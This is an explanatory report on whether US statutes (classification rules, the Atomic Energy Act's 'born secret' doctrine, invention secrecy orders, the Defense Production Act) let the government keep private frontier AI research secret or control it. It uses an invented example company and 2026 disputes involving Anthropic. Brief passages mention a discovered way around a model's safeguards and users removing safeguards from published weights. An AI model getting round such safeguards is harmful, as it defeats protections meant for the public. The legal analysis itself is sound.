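# US legal powers to place private AI work under government secrecy or control

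## What kinds of control are at issue, and why does the government need a law for them?

Private companies build the leading American frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. No US statute gives the federal government a general power to keep this work secret or take it over. Several older statutes may apply in part, but Congress wrote them for nuclear weapons, patents, war production, foreign trade and economic emergencies, and lawyers dispute how far each one extends to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that a comprehensive licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation, though existing laws might accomplish some of its goals. In 2026 officials threatened or used several of these powers against an AI company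 for the first time, and courts have begun to rule.

### What there is to control

A company trains an AI model by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file of weights, knows the model's architecture and has enough computing power can run a copy. Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible in practice. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

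Most customers never handle the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to computers the company runs or rents, and receive answers the same way. The company can cut off one customer, one country or everybody, and restore the service later.

A training method is knowledge of how to get a better model out of the same data and computing power. It may fit into a short paper or one researcher's memory, and a rival may discover it independently. If the government secures only a model's weights, people who know the method could still use it to train another model.

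### Five aims

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats the formal seizure of a company as the most extreme form of government control, and places custody of models, authority over releases and rules on access well short of it. Public debate tends to call all of these nationalisation. A government might have five distinct aims in seeking such control, and a law that serves one may be useless for another.

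The government might want to keep research secret, mainly the training method. It would then need to restrain researchers who could publish a paper, give a talk or take a job with a competitor.

When the government blocks the release of a finished model, the company may still use the model but may not publish its weights or open the service to the public. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Cairo Review describes a dispute from the same period over Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. The government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards and directed a temporary restriction on access, while Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.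 By October, the administration had an unpublished framework for AI models, and Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

Denying access to foreigners does not restrict American customers, but it can disrupt work inside the United States, because export law may treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office as an export (a "deemed export"). Theft is also a concern. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that in June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries.

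Sometimes the government wants more access to a model than the company wants to give. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the legality of such compulsion depends entirely on what the government demands. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026), Hegseth wanted to make the company give up limits it had set on the use of its Claude model, which is a different demand from handing over an existing product.

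Government ownership could mean holding shares, possessing the model weights or taking over the whole company. According to The Cairo Review, the Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in early June 2026 the president expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Even a shareholding needs a legal basis. At a Senate hearing that Lawfare describes, Senator Jack Reed asked the Defense Department what authority it had for its equity stakes in companies. Reed implied that the department had earlier relied on the Defense Production Act, and noted that the Act does not mention equity. The department's witness promised to submit its legal justifications again but would not say when.

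The government can have several of these aims for a single model. In June 2026, when Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public, there were reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### Where a president's authority comes from

Reed's question applies to every form of control, and the answer depends on the kind of legal instrument. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. A regulation is a rule that a federal agency issues under a statute. Agencies must usually follow the steps in the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can set their action aside if they do not. An executive order is a written directive from the president, most often to officials.

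The Defense Production Act shows how statutes, executive orders and regulations fit together. The Act authorises the president to make companies put certain defence contracts ahead of other work. Executive Order 13603 passes that power to six federal agencies. Regulations then set out two grades of priority for these contracts and the order in which a supplier must fill them, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Neither the executive order nor the regulations could oblige a private company to comply if Congress had not passed the statute.

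A president's directive has legal effect only if Congress or the Constitution gives the president the power to issue it, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives the president the main responsibility for foreign affairs, and some orders rest partly on those powers. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. The requirement also applies in foreign affairs. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the president had tried to use a memorandum to make a decision of the International Court of Justice enforceable inside the United States. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum had no legal effect, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president the power to issue it.

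The president can tell the Commerce Department what to do because it belongs to the executive branch, but needs separate legal authority to command an AI company. The government could argue that a model able to break into military networks is a matter of defence and so falls under the president's power as commander in chief. But the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman in the steel seizure case of 1952 even though his lawyers cited the Korean War.

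Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models avoids much of this difficulty because, at least on paper, it compels nothing from companies. It rejects licensing and requires agencies to run a voluntary scheme that gives developers a 30-day route for granting the government access before release.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to submit reports, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the Act remained in force. Congress can also ratify an order whose legal basis is doubtful. Richards recounts that in *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order on an Alaskan oil reserve, whether or not the president had the authority to include the disputed land when he issued it.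 Congress could similarly pass an Act that provides a legal basis for a control over AI that lacks one today.

### Why ordinary classification does not cover independent private work

Classification, the system of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret markings, seems like the natural tool for keeping dangerous research secret. President Obama set out the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. That month the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification from within the National Archives, issued new procedures for appeals under the order (ISOO, 2026). The office's director also names the order as the source of the classification rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

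Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to make original classification decisions.
- The government owns the information, produced it or had someone produce it, or has it under its control.
- The information falls within a listed category.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

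The details of a dangerous AI model could meet most of these conditions. The listed categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage if the model could, say, disable a power grid. But the details fail the second condition, because the government did not make the model, order it or buy it. Obama also wrote that condition into the definition of "information", so knowledge with none of these ties to the government is not information under the order, however dangerous it may be.

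"Control" leaves the most room for argument, since the order does not define it. The rest of the order weakens any argument an agency might make that its power to regulate a company's technology puts that technology under government control. The order covers records in private hands if they are subject to an agency's control under the terms of a contract, licence, certificate or grant. Its sanctions likewise apply to government officers and employees, and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The sanctions are measures such as reprimand, dismissal and loss of access to classified information, few of which would affect a company without such access. Criminal penalties for leaks come from separate statutes. An agency would have a better argument if the company had accepted a government licence, depending on the licence's terms.

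A president could also rewrite the order and delete the ownership condition. That would change what officials may classify, but a company with no ties to the government could still ask what law requires it to obey the classification. The government's best answer is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution and exists apart from any grant by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) treats such statements as dicta, remarks that are not part of a ruling. *Egan* also concerned a security clearance, and the power to decide who may see the government's secrets is much smaller than the power to forbid outsiders to publish their own discoveries.

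Congress has passed separate laws where it wanted secrecy to extend further. The Atomic Energy Act sets its own rules for nuclear information, and Order 13526 does not change them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes ordinary classified information as "born in the open", meaning that it becomes secret only when the government acts. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear information is secret from the start and remains so until the government releases it.

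### The example company

This report uses an invented US developer, the example company, to test each law on the same facts. The company's researchers have found a training method that produces much better models at the same cost. The company has used this method to train a frontier model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. It holds the weights and has not published them, but it sells access to the model over the internet. Some of its researchers are foreign nationals who work in its American offices. The company has not filed a patent application. It has never had a government contract or grant, and nobody has shown it classified information.

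The government cannot use ordinary classification to control this company's work. An official who learned of the training method could not classify it, and the researchers could publish it unless another law prohibited them from doing so. If a government laboratory tested the model, officials could classify the laboratory's findings, but not the company's own weights and notes. Work done under a classified contract could be classified, but the company has no such contract.

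The government would have to look elsewhere, and the candidates serve different aims:

- The Atomic Energy Act might keep research secret, so far as the research counts as Restricted Data, the Act's category of nuclear information.
- The Invention Secrecy Act might also keep research secret, through orders that bar the disclosure of an invention and withhold its patent.
- The Defense Production Act might compel supply.
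- Seizure powers might give the government ownership of the weights or of the company.
- Export controls might deny access to foreigners, and might block a release if publishing weights counts as an export.
- Emergency economic powers might deny access to foreigners by prohibiting transactions with them.
- Voluntary review, which rests on an executive order, might block or delay a release if companies cannot in practice refuse to take part.
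- Purchasing rules might secure supply on the government's terms, through contract conditions or the threat of excluding a company as a supply-chain risk.

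## Can private AI research be secret from the moment it exists?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, a rule known as "born secret" or "born classified". The government has applied this rule to private work. The Act does not cover ordinary AI research, but a capable model might produce information about nuclear weapons, and some writers treat the Act as a precedent for a law on AI research.

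### How Congress came to make nuclear information secret

Physicists began withholding their own results before the government asked them to. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues in February 1939 not to publish work on nuclear fission. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. One withheld paper indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The Army later imposed strict secrecy on the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

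Senator Brien McMahon's first bill for peacetime control, introduced in December 1945, would have undone much of this. It would have let basic science circulate freely and allowed a new Atomic Energy Commission to restrict only "related technical information". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) traces how McMahon's Senate committee abandoned that distinction over the next four months. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada had strengthened the case for security, and the line between science and technique was hard to draw. The senators put the whole subject into one category, Restricted Data, and changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material.

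Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely so that private companies could build reactors, but kept the secrecy provisions almost as they were.

### What counts as Restricted Data

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and other materials that the Commission adds to the list;
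- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category.

The supporting definitions are broad. "Design" covers plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research and development data behind that information. Research and development includes theoretical analysis, so a calculation can be Restricted Data even if nobody has built anything. An "atomic weapon" is a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, prototype or test device. The missile that carries a warhead does not count if it is separable. No clause refers to who produced or owns the information, whereas ordinary classification requires some government tie.

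Only an official decision takes information out of the category. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* provisions require the Energy Department, which now holds the Commission's powers over secrecy, to review the whole category continuously and declassify data that people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department shares the decision when the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, and the president settles any disagreement.

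Quist reports that under Energy Department rules issued in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers. The rule is hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act, under which the information was already secret before any such decision. A company accused of disclosing its own work could argue that neither official had classified it, and the government could answer that a department's rule does not change an Act of Congress.

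The criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, a person who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison. A person who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. Both penalties apply whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* section, acquiring the data with harmful intent also carries up to life in prison. A lesser offence, with a fine of up to $12,500, requires no expectation of harm but covers only people with a past or present official tie, such as government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees.

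The government can also go to court before anyone publishes. The U.S. Code allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against any person who, in the Commission's judgment, is about to violate the Act.

### How the Act came to cover private work

The legislative record contains conflicting evidence about whether Congress meant to cover private research. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from communicating military information "discovered or developed by private persons". At least some senators therefore knew of the gap when they wrote the new law. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the section to private activities raised difficulties, and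 suggested an amendment to make clear that the source of the information did not matter. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did not amend the section. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, recounts these exchanges in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report.

For most of the 1950s the Commission avoided the problem by sharing nuclear data only with companies that accepted its secrecy rules in a contract or permit. In March 1950, however, it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

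A harder case arose in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so an American company might not need the government's data. In April 1961 the Commission amended its permit rules so that its conditions applied whether or not a company wanted access to that data. Later in the decade it asked four companies to stop private centrifuge research, and all four did.

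Because everyone complied, no court had to decide whether the Commission was right. A 1980 article in the *George Washington Law Review*, which the House committee reprinted, argued that the Commission was probably wrong. In the debates on the 1954 Act, almost every reference to Restricted Data treated it as information from the government's own programme. The Act also denied the Commission any power over information except what the law granted. The Commission had opposed that provision because it seemed intended to remove implied powers.

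The article conceded that the definition, read alone, was broad enough to include private work. But it argued that courts should require an explicit statement from Congress before reading a law in a way that raises constitutional doubts. It found no sign that Congress knew anyone might use the Act to stop a newspaper or magazine from publishing. The Act's wording favours the government, but much of the history supports a narrower reading.

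### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 a publisher finally refused to comply. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, had asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate government secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by physicists who reviewed a draft of his article and later helped the defence, describes his research. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. The government never argued that he had seen classified material. His article was called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Samuel Day, the magazine's managing editor, believed that the mystique around the bomb did little to stop foreign governments and mainly kept the American public out of the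 debate.

The four physicists found that the draft contained serious technical errors and gave none of the sizes or proportions a bomb designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. Most saw no harm in publication, but one, George Stanford, worried that it might prompt a weapons effort that would not otherwise have begun.

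On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, disagreed with the magazine's main defence, which was that the information was already public. He found concepts in the article that he did not find in public sources, and cited an affidavit to the same effect from Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950. Warren also reasoned that selecting and combining scattered facts takes skill and may produce new knowledge. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph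 in *Life* magazine.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and many capable scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test. He replied to the argument that others would eventually develop it anyway by saying that time itself can be very important.

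An order against publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government might stop a newspaper from revealing troop movements in wartime, and Warren considered the technical details of a hydrogen bomb comparable. He also distinguished his case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren noted that the study was historical and that the government had not convincingly explained the harm. He thought the "most vital difference" was that a specific statute prohibited the disclosure of Restricted Data.

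Warren rested his conclusion largely on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while a mistaken ruling against the government might open the way to nuclear annihilation. He gave much more attention to how bad each error would be than to how likely it was. Applied strictly, his argument would justify suppressing almost any publication for which someone could describe a large enough catastrophe.

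Warren offered the parties mediation before a panel of five. That offer failed, and he granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the lawsuit after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, which made the dispute moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October, and The Progressive ran Morland's article in its November issue. Under a settlement in September 1980, the court released about 95 percent of the secret case papers. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone, but he refused to remove his orders from the record.

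### What the case settled

Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating Restricted Data, that the Act applied to the magazine and its writer, and that the Act's terms were neither too vague nor too broad. Parker (2009) writes in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. The ruling was preliminary, though, and Warren was a trial judge, so later judges may find his reasoning persuasive but are free to reject it. No appeals court reviewed it.

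Warren never ruled expressly on the born-secret doctrine. The government had told him that even Morland's original work was "classified at birth", and the House Committee on Government Operations considered it arguable that he had tacitly agreed. It is therefore still unsettled whether the Act validly covers information that a private person works out independently.

Warren wrote that the threatened harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute authorising one. Government lawyers who wanted to stop the publication of a dangerous AI method could cite that sentence, but it would not help them much, because Warren had treated the existence of a statute as the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case.

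### Can an AI model contain Restricted Data?

Most AI research is not Restricted Data, however dangerous it may be, because the Atomic Energy Act limits that category to information about atomic weapons, special nuclear material or nuclear energy. A better training method is outside those subjects, and so is a technique for breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Officials cannot bring a model under the Act by comparing it to a nuclear weapon.

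On the government's reading of the Restricted Data definition, however, a model's output can be secret as soon as the model generates it, even if neither the user nor the company knows. For example, a user might ask about thermonuclear weapons, and the model might combine published physics into a correct description of a design that the government has never declassified. The definition does not require a human author, and Warren had already accepted that an article drawn partly from public sources could contain Restricted Data.

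To convict the company, prosecutors would still have to prove that it had reason to believe the information would harm the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The Energy Department could strengthen their case by warning the company, as it warned *The Progressive*. But the department's 1998 rule requires the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally whether to classify private information. That is impractical for a service that writes new text for every customer.

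An official decision could also confirm sensitive information. Models make mistakes, and a user who receives several bomb designs may not know which of them would work. If the department declared one to be Restricted Data, it would show the user which one was right. A federal appeals court described a similar problem with leaked secrets in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), observing that readers treat reports from uncertain sources with caution but believe an official who is in a position to know.

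It is even harder to say whether the law could cover a model's weights. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to communicate "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". A prosecutor could argue that weights incorporate a bomb design if they reliably produce one, even though nobody can read the design in the numbers. The provision also covers a "model", but Congress put that word between "plan" and "instrument" in the 1950s, so it presumably meant a physical model.

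The prosecutor's argument would be strongest if the company had trained the model on a document containing Restricted Data and the model could reproduce it. It would be weaker if the model worked out the design from ordinary physics, as a gifted physicist might. The Act makes the physicist's finished design secret, but it does not treat the ability to produce one as Restricted Data. Quist notes that the Act does not forbid a person to generate such data, only to communicate it to unauthorised people. If a court held that this ability made the model's weights Restricted Data, a general-purpose product would fall under nuclear secrecy because of a tiny part of what it can do, and the developer's own engineers might need security clearances to work on it.

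### Proposals to copy the Act for AI

The idea that other technologies might need similar treatment is old. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that such conflicts could recur, for example over recombinant DNA, which might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. The federation recommended settling these disputes out of court.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a statute in which Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify forms of AI research, including research done outside the government. Anyone who published classified research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. Under an accompanying licensing system, the government would approve the training of models, the release of their weights and access to them over the internet. Licensing would deal with finished models,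 leaving classification to deal with the discoveries that make better ones possible.

The proposal leaves open whether AI research would be born secret. In one passage, agencies have authority to classify research, which suggests that it would stay open until an official acted. In another, researchers release their findings when the government has declassified them, which would make the research secret from the start. The second version would be far more restrictive, because researchers would need permission to release even harmless work. Mark and Scher do not specifically endorse prioritizing these policies. They expect either version to face a serious constitutional challenge because it would restrain speech before publication.

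They call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent, comparing computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They cautiously suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there have been no widely publicised reports of anyone else having one. But physical obstacles may explain much of this. A group that learned how a hydrogen bomb works would still need plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial base. An AI developer needs computing power, but a better training method reduces the amount needed for a given result, and a developer with a stolen copy of the weights doesn't have to train the model at all.

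When Congress wrote the 1946 Act, nearly all the secret knowledge had come from one government project, whereas many companies, universities and foreign laboratories do AI research and publish a good deal of it openly. Even for nuclear science, the Senate's 1946 report on the bill accepted that other nations would discover the same facts and that secrecy offered only temporary protection. Warren's point about the value of time applies here, since a government might gladly accept a one-year lead, but it is less likely to get one when many groups are working on the same problem and any of them may publish.

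Congress could also restrict the whole field of atomic energy in 1946 because it had no place in most people's daily lives. Within eight years companies wanted to build reactors, and Congress had to give them access to some of the data. AI is already a commercial product, so a law covering "all data concerning" the training of frontier models would restrict what engineers could tell suppliers, customers and prospective employees about routine work. A narrower law would have to separate dangerous methods from ordinary ones, a task like the one McMahon's committee gave up.

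Secrecy can also alert a rival. In early 1942 G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission and that the leading physicists in the field no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb. Sudden silence from well-known AI researchers might have a similar effect, although AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

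The withheld graphite paper is better evidence for secrecy. It concerned a single result, the few scientists who knew of it cooperated, and the rival programme went wrong without it. A training method known to only one company might be comparable. But Congress could protect such a method by authorizing secrecy decisions on individual discoveries, as it already does with secrecy orders on patent applications, without making a whole field secret from birth.

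### The example company under the Act

The example company's training method is not Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act does not stop its researchers from publishing it. The same is true of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

If testers found that the model could describe a working nuclear weapon in more detail than any public source, the energy secretary could determine in writing that particular answers were Restricted Data. If the company kept supplying them after a warning, it would risk prosecution, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The lesser offence would not apply, because the company has no government contract or licence. The company could probably comply by blocking only those answers.

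Blocking would help little if the company wanted to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could try to remove the safeguards. The government might then seek an injunction, arguing that the weights incorporate Restricted Data. It could cite the broad wording of the criminal provision and Warren's opinion, but it would have to persuade a court to extend both from an article about the hydrogen bomb to a product with thousands of other uses.

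## Can the patent system be used to keep an AI invention secret?

The government can use the patent system to keep a private AI invention secret, but only if somebody applies for a patent on it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, which bars disclosure and holds back the patent. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, this Act covers every field of technology, but it doesn't make an invention secret until the office issues an order.

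Secrecy orders began as temporary measures in the two world wars. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) recounts that by 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime powers and release the inventions still under orders. Congress responded by making the powers permanent.

### From application to secrecy order

A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must explain the invention in the application well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The patent office ordinarily publishes applications, so an application for a dangerous invention would ordinarily become public instructions for making and using it.

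The patent office screens every application first. In a court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the examiners' union said that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do this work alongside their other duties and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The union had reason to play down the task because it was contesting an executive order that had removed patent staff from union representation on security grounds. IPWatchdog's *Trump Order Bars USPTO Patents Employees from POPA Membership* (2025) reports that the White House had called the review essential to keeping militarily useful inventions from enemies.

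The examiners work from a list of sensitive technologies, and the current list is classified. The 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released a 2009 version with the same broad headings, including "Computers", but blacked out the entries beneath them. An AI company therefore cannot find out in advance whether training methods are on the list.

If the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance through rights it acquired by paying for the research, the head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. The commissioner of patents must then order secrecy.

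Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* section, a secrecy order on a purely private invention requires two decisions. The commissioner of patents first decides whether publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If so, the commissioner lets the Energy Department, the Defense Department and other agencies designated by the president inspect the application. The commissioner must issue the order if one of those agencies concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, and cannot issue it otherwise.

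The stricter wording protects private inventors less than it seems to. Both tests depend on an agency's own opinion, the Act does not define national security, and no court reviews the finding before the order takes effect. The Act does at least require a security reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that in 2012 the patent office asked for public comments on withholding patents to protect the country's economic security. Congress has not added economic security as a ground.

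### What an order does

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the patent office, describes three types of order:

- The first type controls exports but otherwise permits the widest use of the technical information. It also lets the applicant seek patents in certain countries.
- The second type applies to applications that contain classified information, which the applicant must protect like any other classified material.
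- The third type, a general secrecy order, covers everything else.

A private AI invention with no classified content would probably come under a general secrecy order. Its standard wording forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees. The applicant can ask for a permit to tell particular people. Section 181 requires secrecy but does not forbid the inventor from continuing to use the invention privately.

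The patent office keeps examining the application until it is ready to grant a patent, and then stops. A secrecy order lasts one year, but the office must renew it each time the responsible agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders can continue without annual renewal during a war or a national emergency declared by the president. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration had this effect until 1979.

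An applicant can petition to have the order lifted. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision, and the applicant can appeal to the secretary of commerce. The office expects about five petitions a year. Nestor thinks petitions are unlikely to succeed, partly because the applicant may not know why the agency wanted the order.

Breaking a secrecy order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to patent attorney Hansen (2026) in *Your patent sucks*. The applicant may also lose the patent and any right to compensation. The offence requires knowledge of the order, so a researcher elsewhere who discovers the same thing and publishes it without knowing about the order does not commit it.

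The Act also prevents inventors from avoiding review by applying abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since they filed a US application. A US application counts as a request for the licence, and inventors who want to file abroad first can petition for one. The rule covers patent applications, so inventors do not need the licence to publish a scientific paper or sell a product.

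### Compensation

An inventor can seek compensation from the agency behind the order once the patent office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of the amount it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest while the order remains in force. An inventor who does not seek compensation from the agency can sue after the government lifts the order and the patent issues.

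Inventors often fail to prove a loss. Hansen points out that if an invention has never reached the market, there may be no evidence of what it would have earned. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

American courts have rejected many software patents for claiming abstract ideas. If the patent office rejected an AI developer's training method for that reason, the developer could not claim compensation under the Act, even if the secrecy order had kept the method secret throughout the examination.

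### How often the government uses the power

The patent office's figures, which appear in Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, run to September 2024, the end of that fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
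| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. The patent office issued about one new order that year for every 1,700 applications, based on the examiners' union's figure of roughly 600,000 applications a year. For fiscal 2025, Hansen reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. He cites no source for either figure, and the official series that the Federation publishes ends a year earlier.

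Private inventors have sometimes received a much larger share of new secrecy orders. They received 43 of 85 in fiscal 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and 506 of 774 in 1991, in fields that included semiconductors and software. The recent low numbers therefore reflect how agencies now use the Act, which would allow many more orders on private work.

No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be publicly documented. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the official figures do not break orders down by technology and an order forbids the applicant from discussing the invention.

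### What happened to private inventors

The closest precedents for AI come from cryptography, another field in which private researchers produced work that intelligence agencies wanted to control. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained a secrecy order on the Phasorphone, a device that scrambled calls to prevent eavesdropping. Its inventors complained to the press, and the agency had the order lifted within months. The same year, the government imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after the university protested. In both cases the inventors prevailed through publicity, and no court ruled on the government's power to impose the orders.

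Inventors who sought compensation fared worse. James Constant worked on a radar system that could track shipping containers and parts on an assembly line. He was under a secrecy order from 1969 to 1971, and the courts denied him damages in 1982. Otto Halpern, a physicist who had invented a way to evade radar, won a procedural victory in 1958. A federal appeals court held that his compensation claim could go to a closed trial while his secrecy order remained in force, if the trial did not seriously risk revealing military secrets.

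Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied to patent a method for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. The government put their application under secrecy orders starting in 2009. The couple sued the Air Force in 2014 for compensation and argued that the orders violated the First Amendment. The court dismissed the First Amendment claim because the government had already lifted the orders, and the couple settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

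### Does compulsory secrecy work?

The economist Daniel Gross studied the largest use of these powers in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, a 2019 working paper. During the Second World War the patent office put secrecy orders on around 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and it lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Gross compared technologies that had been under orders with others that had not. He found that firms whose inventions became secret shifted their patenting towards other fields. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to commercialise and reduced the later work that built on them. But the orders seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

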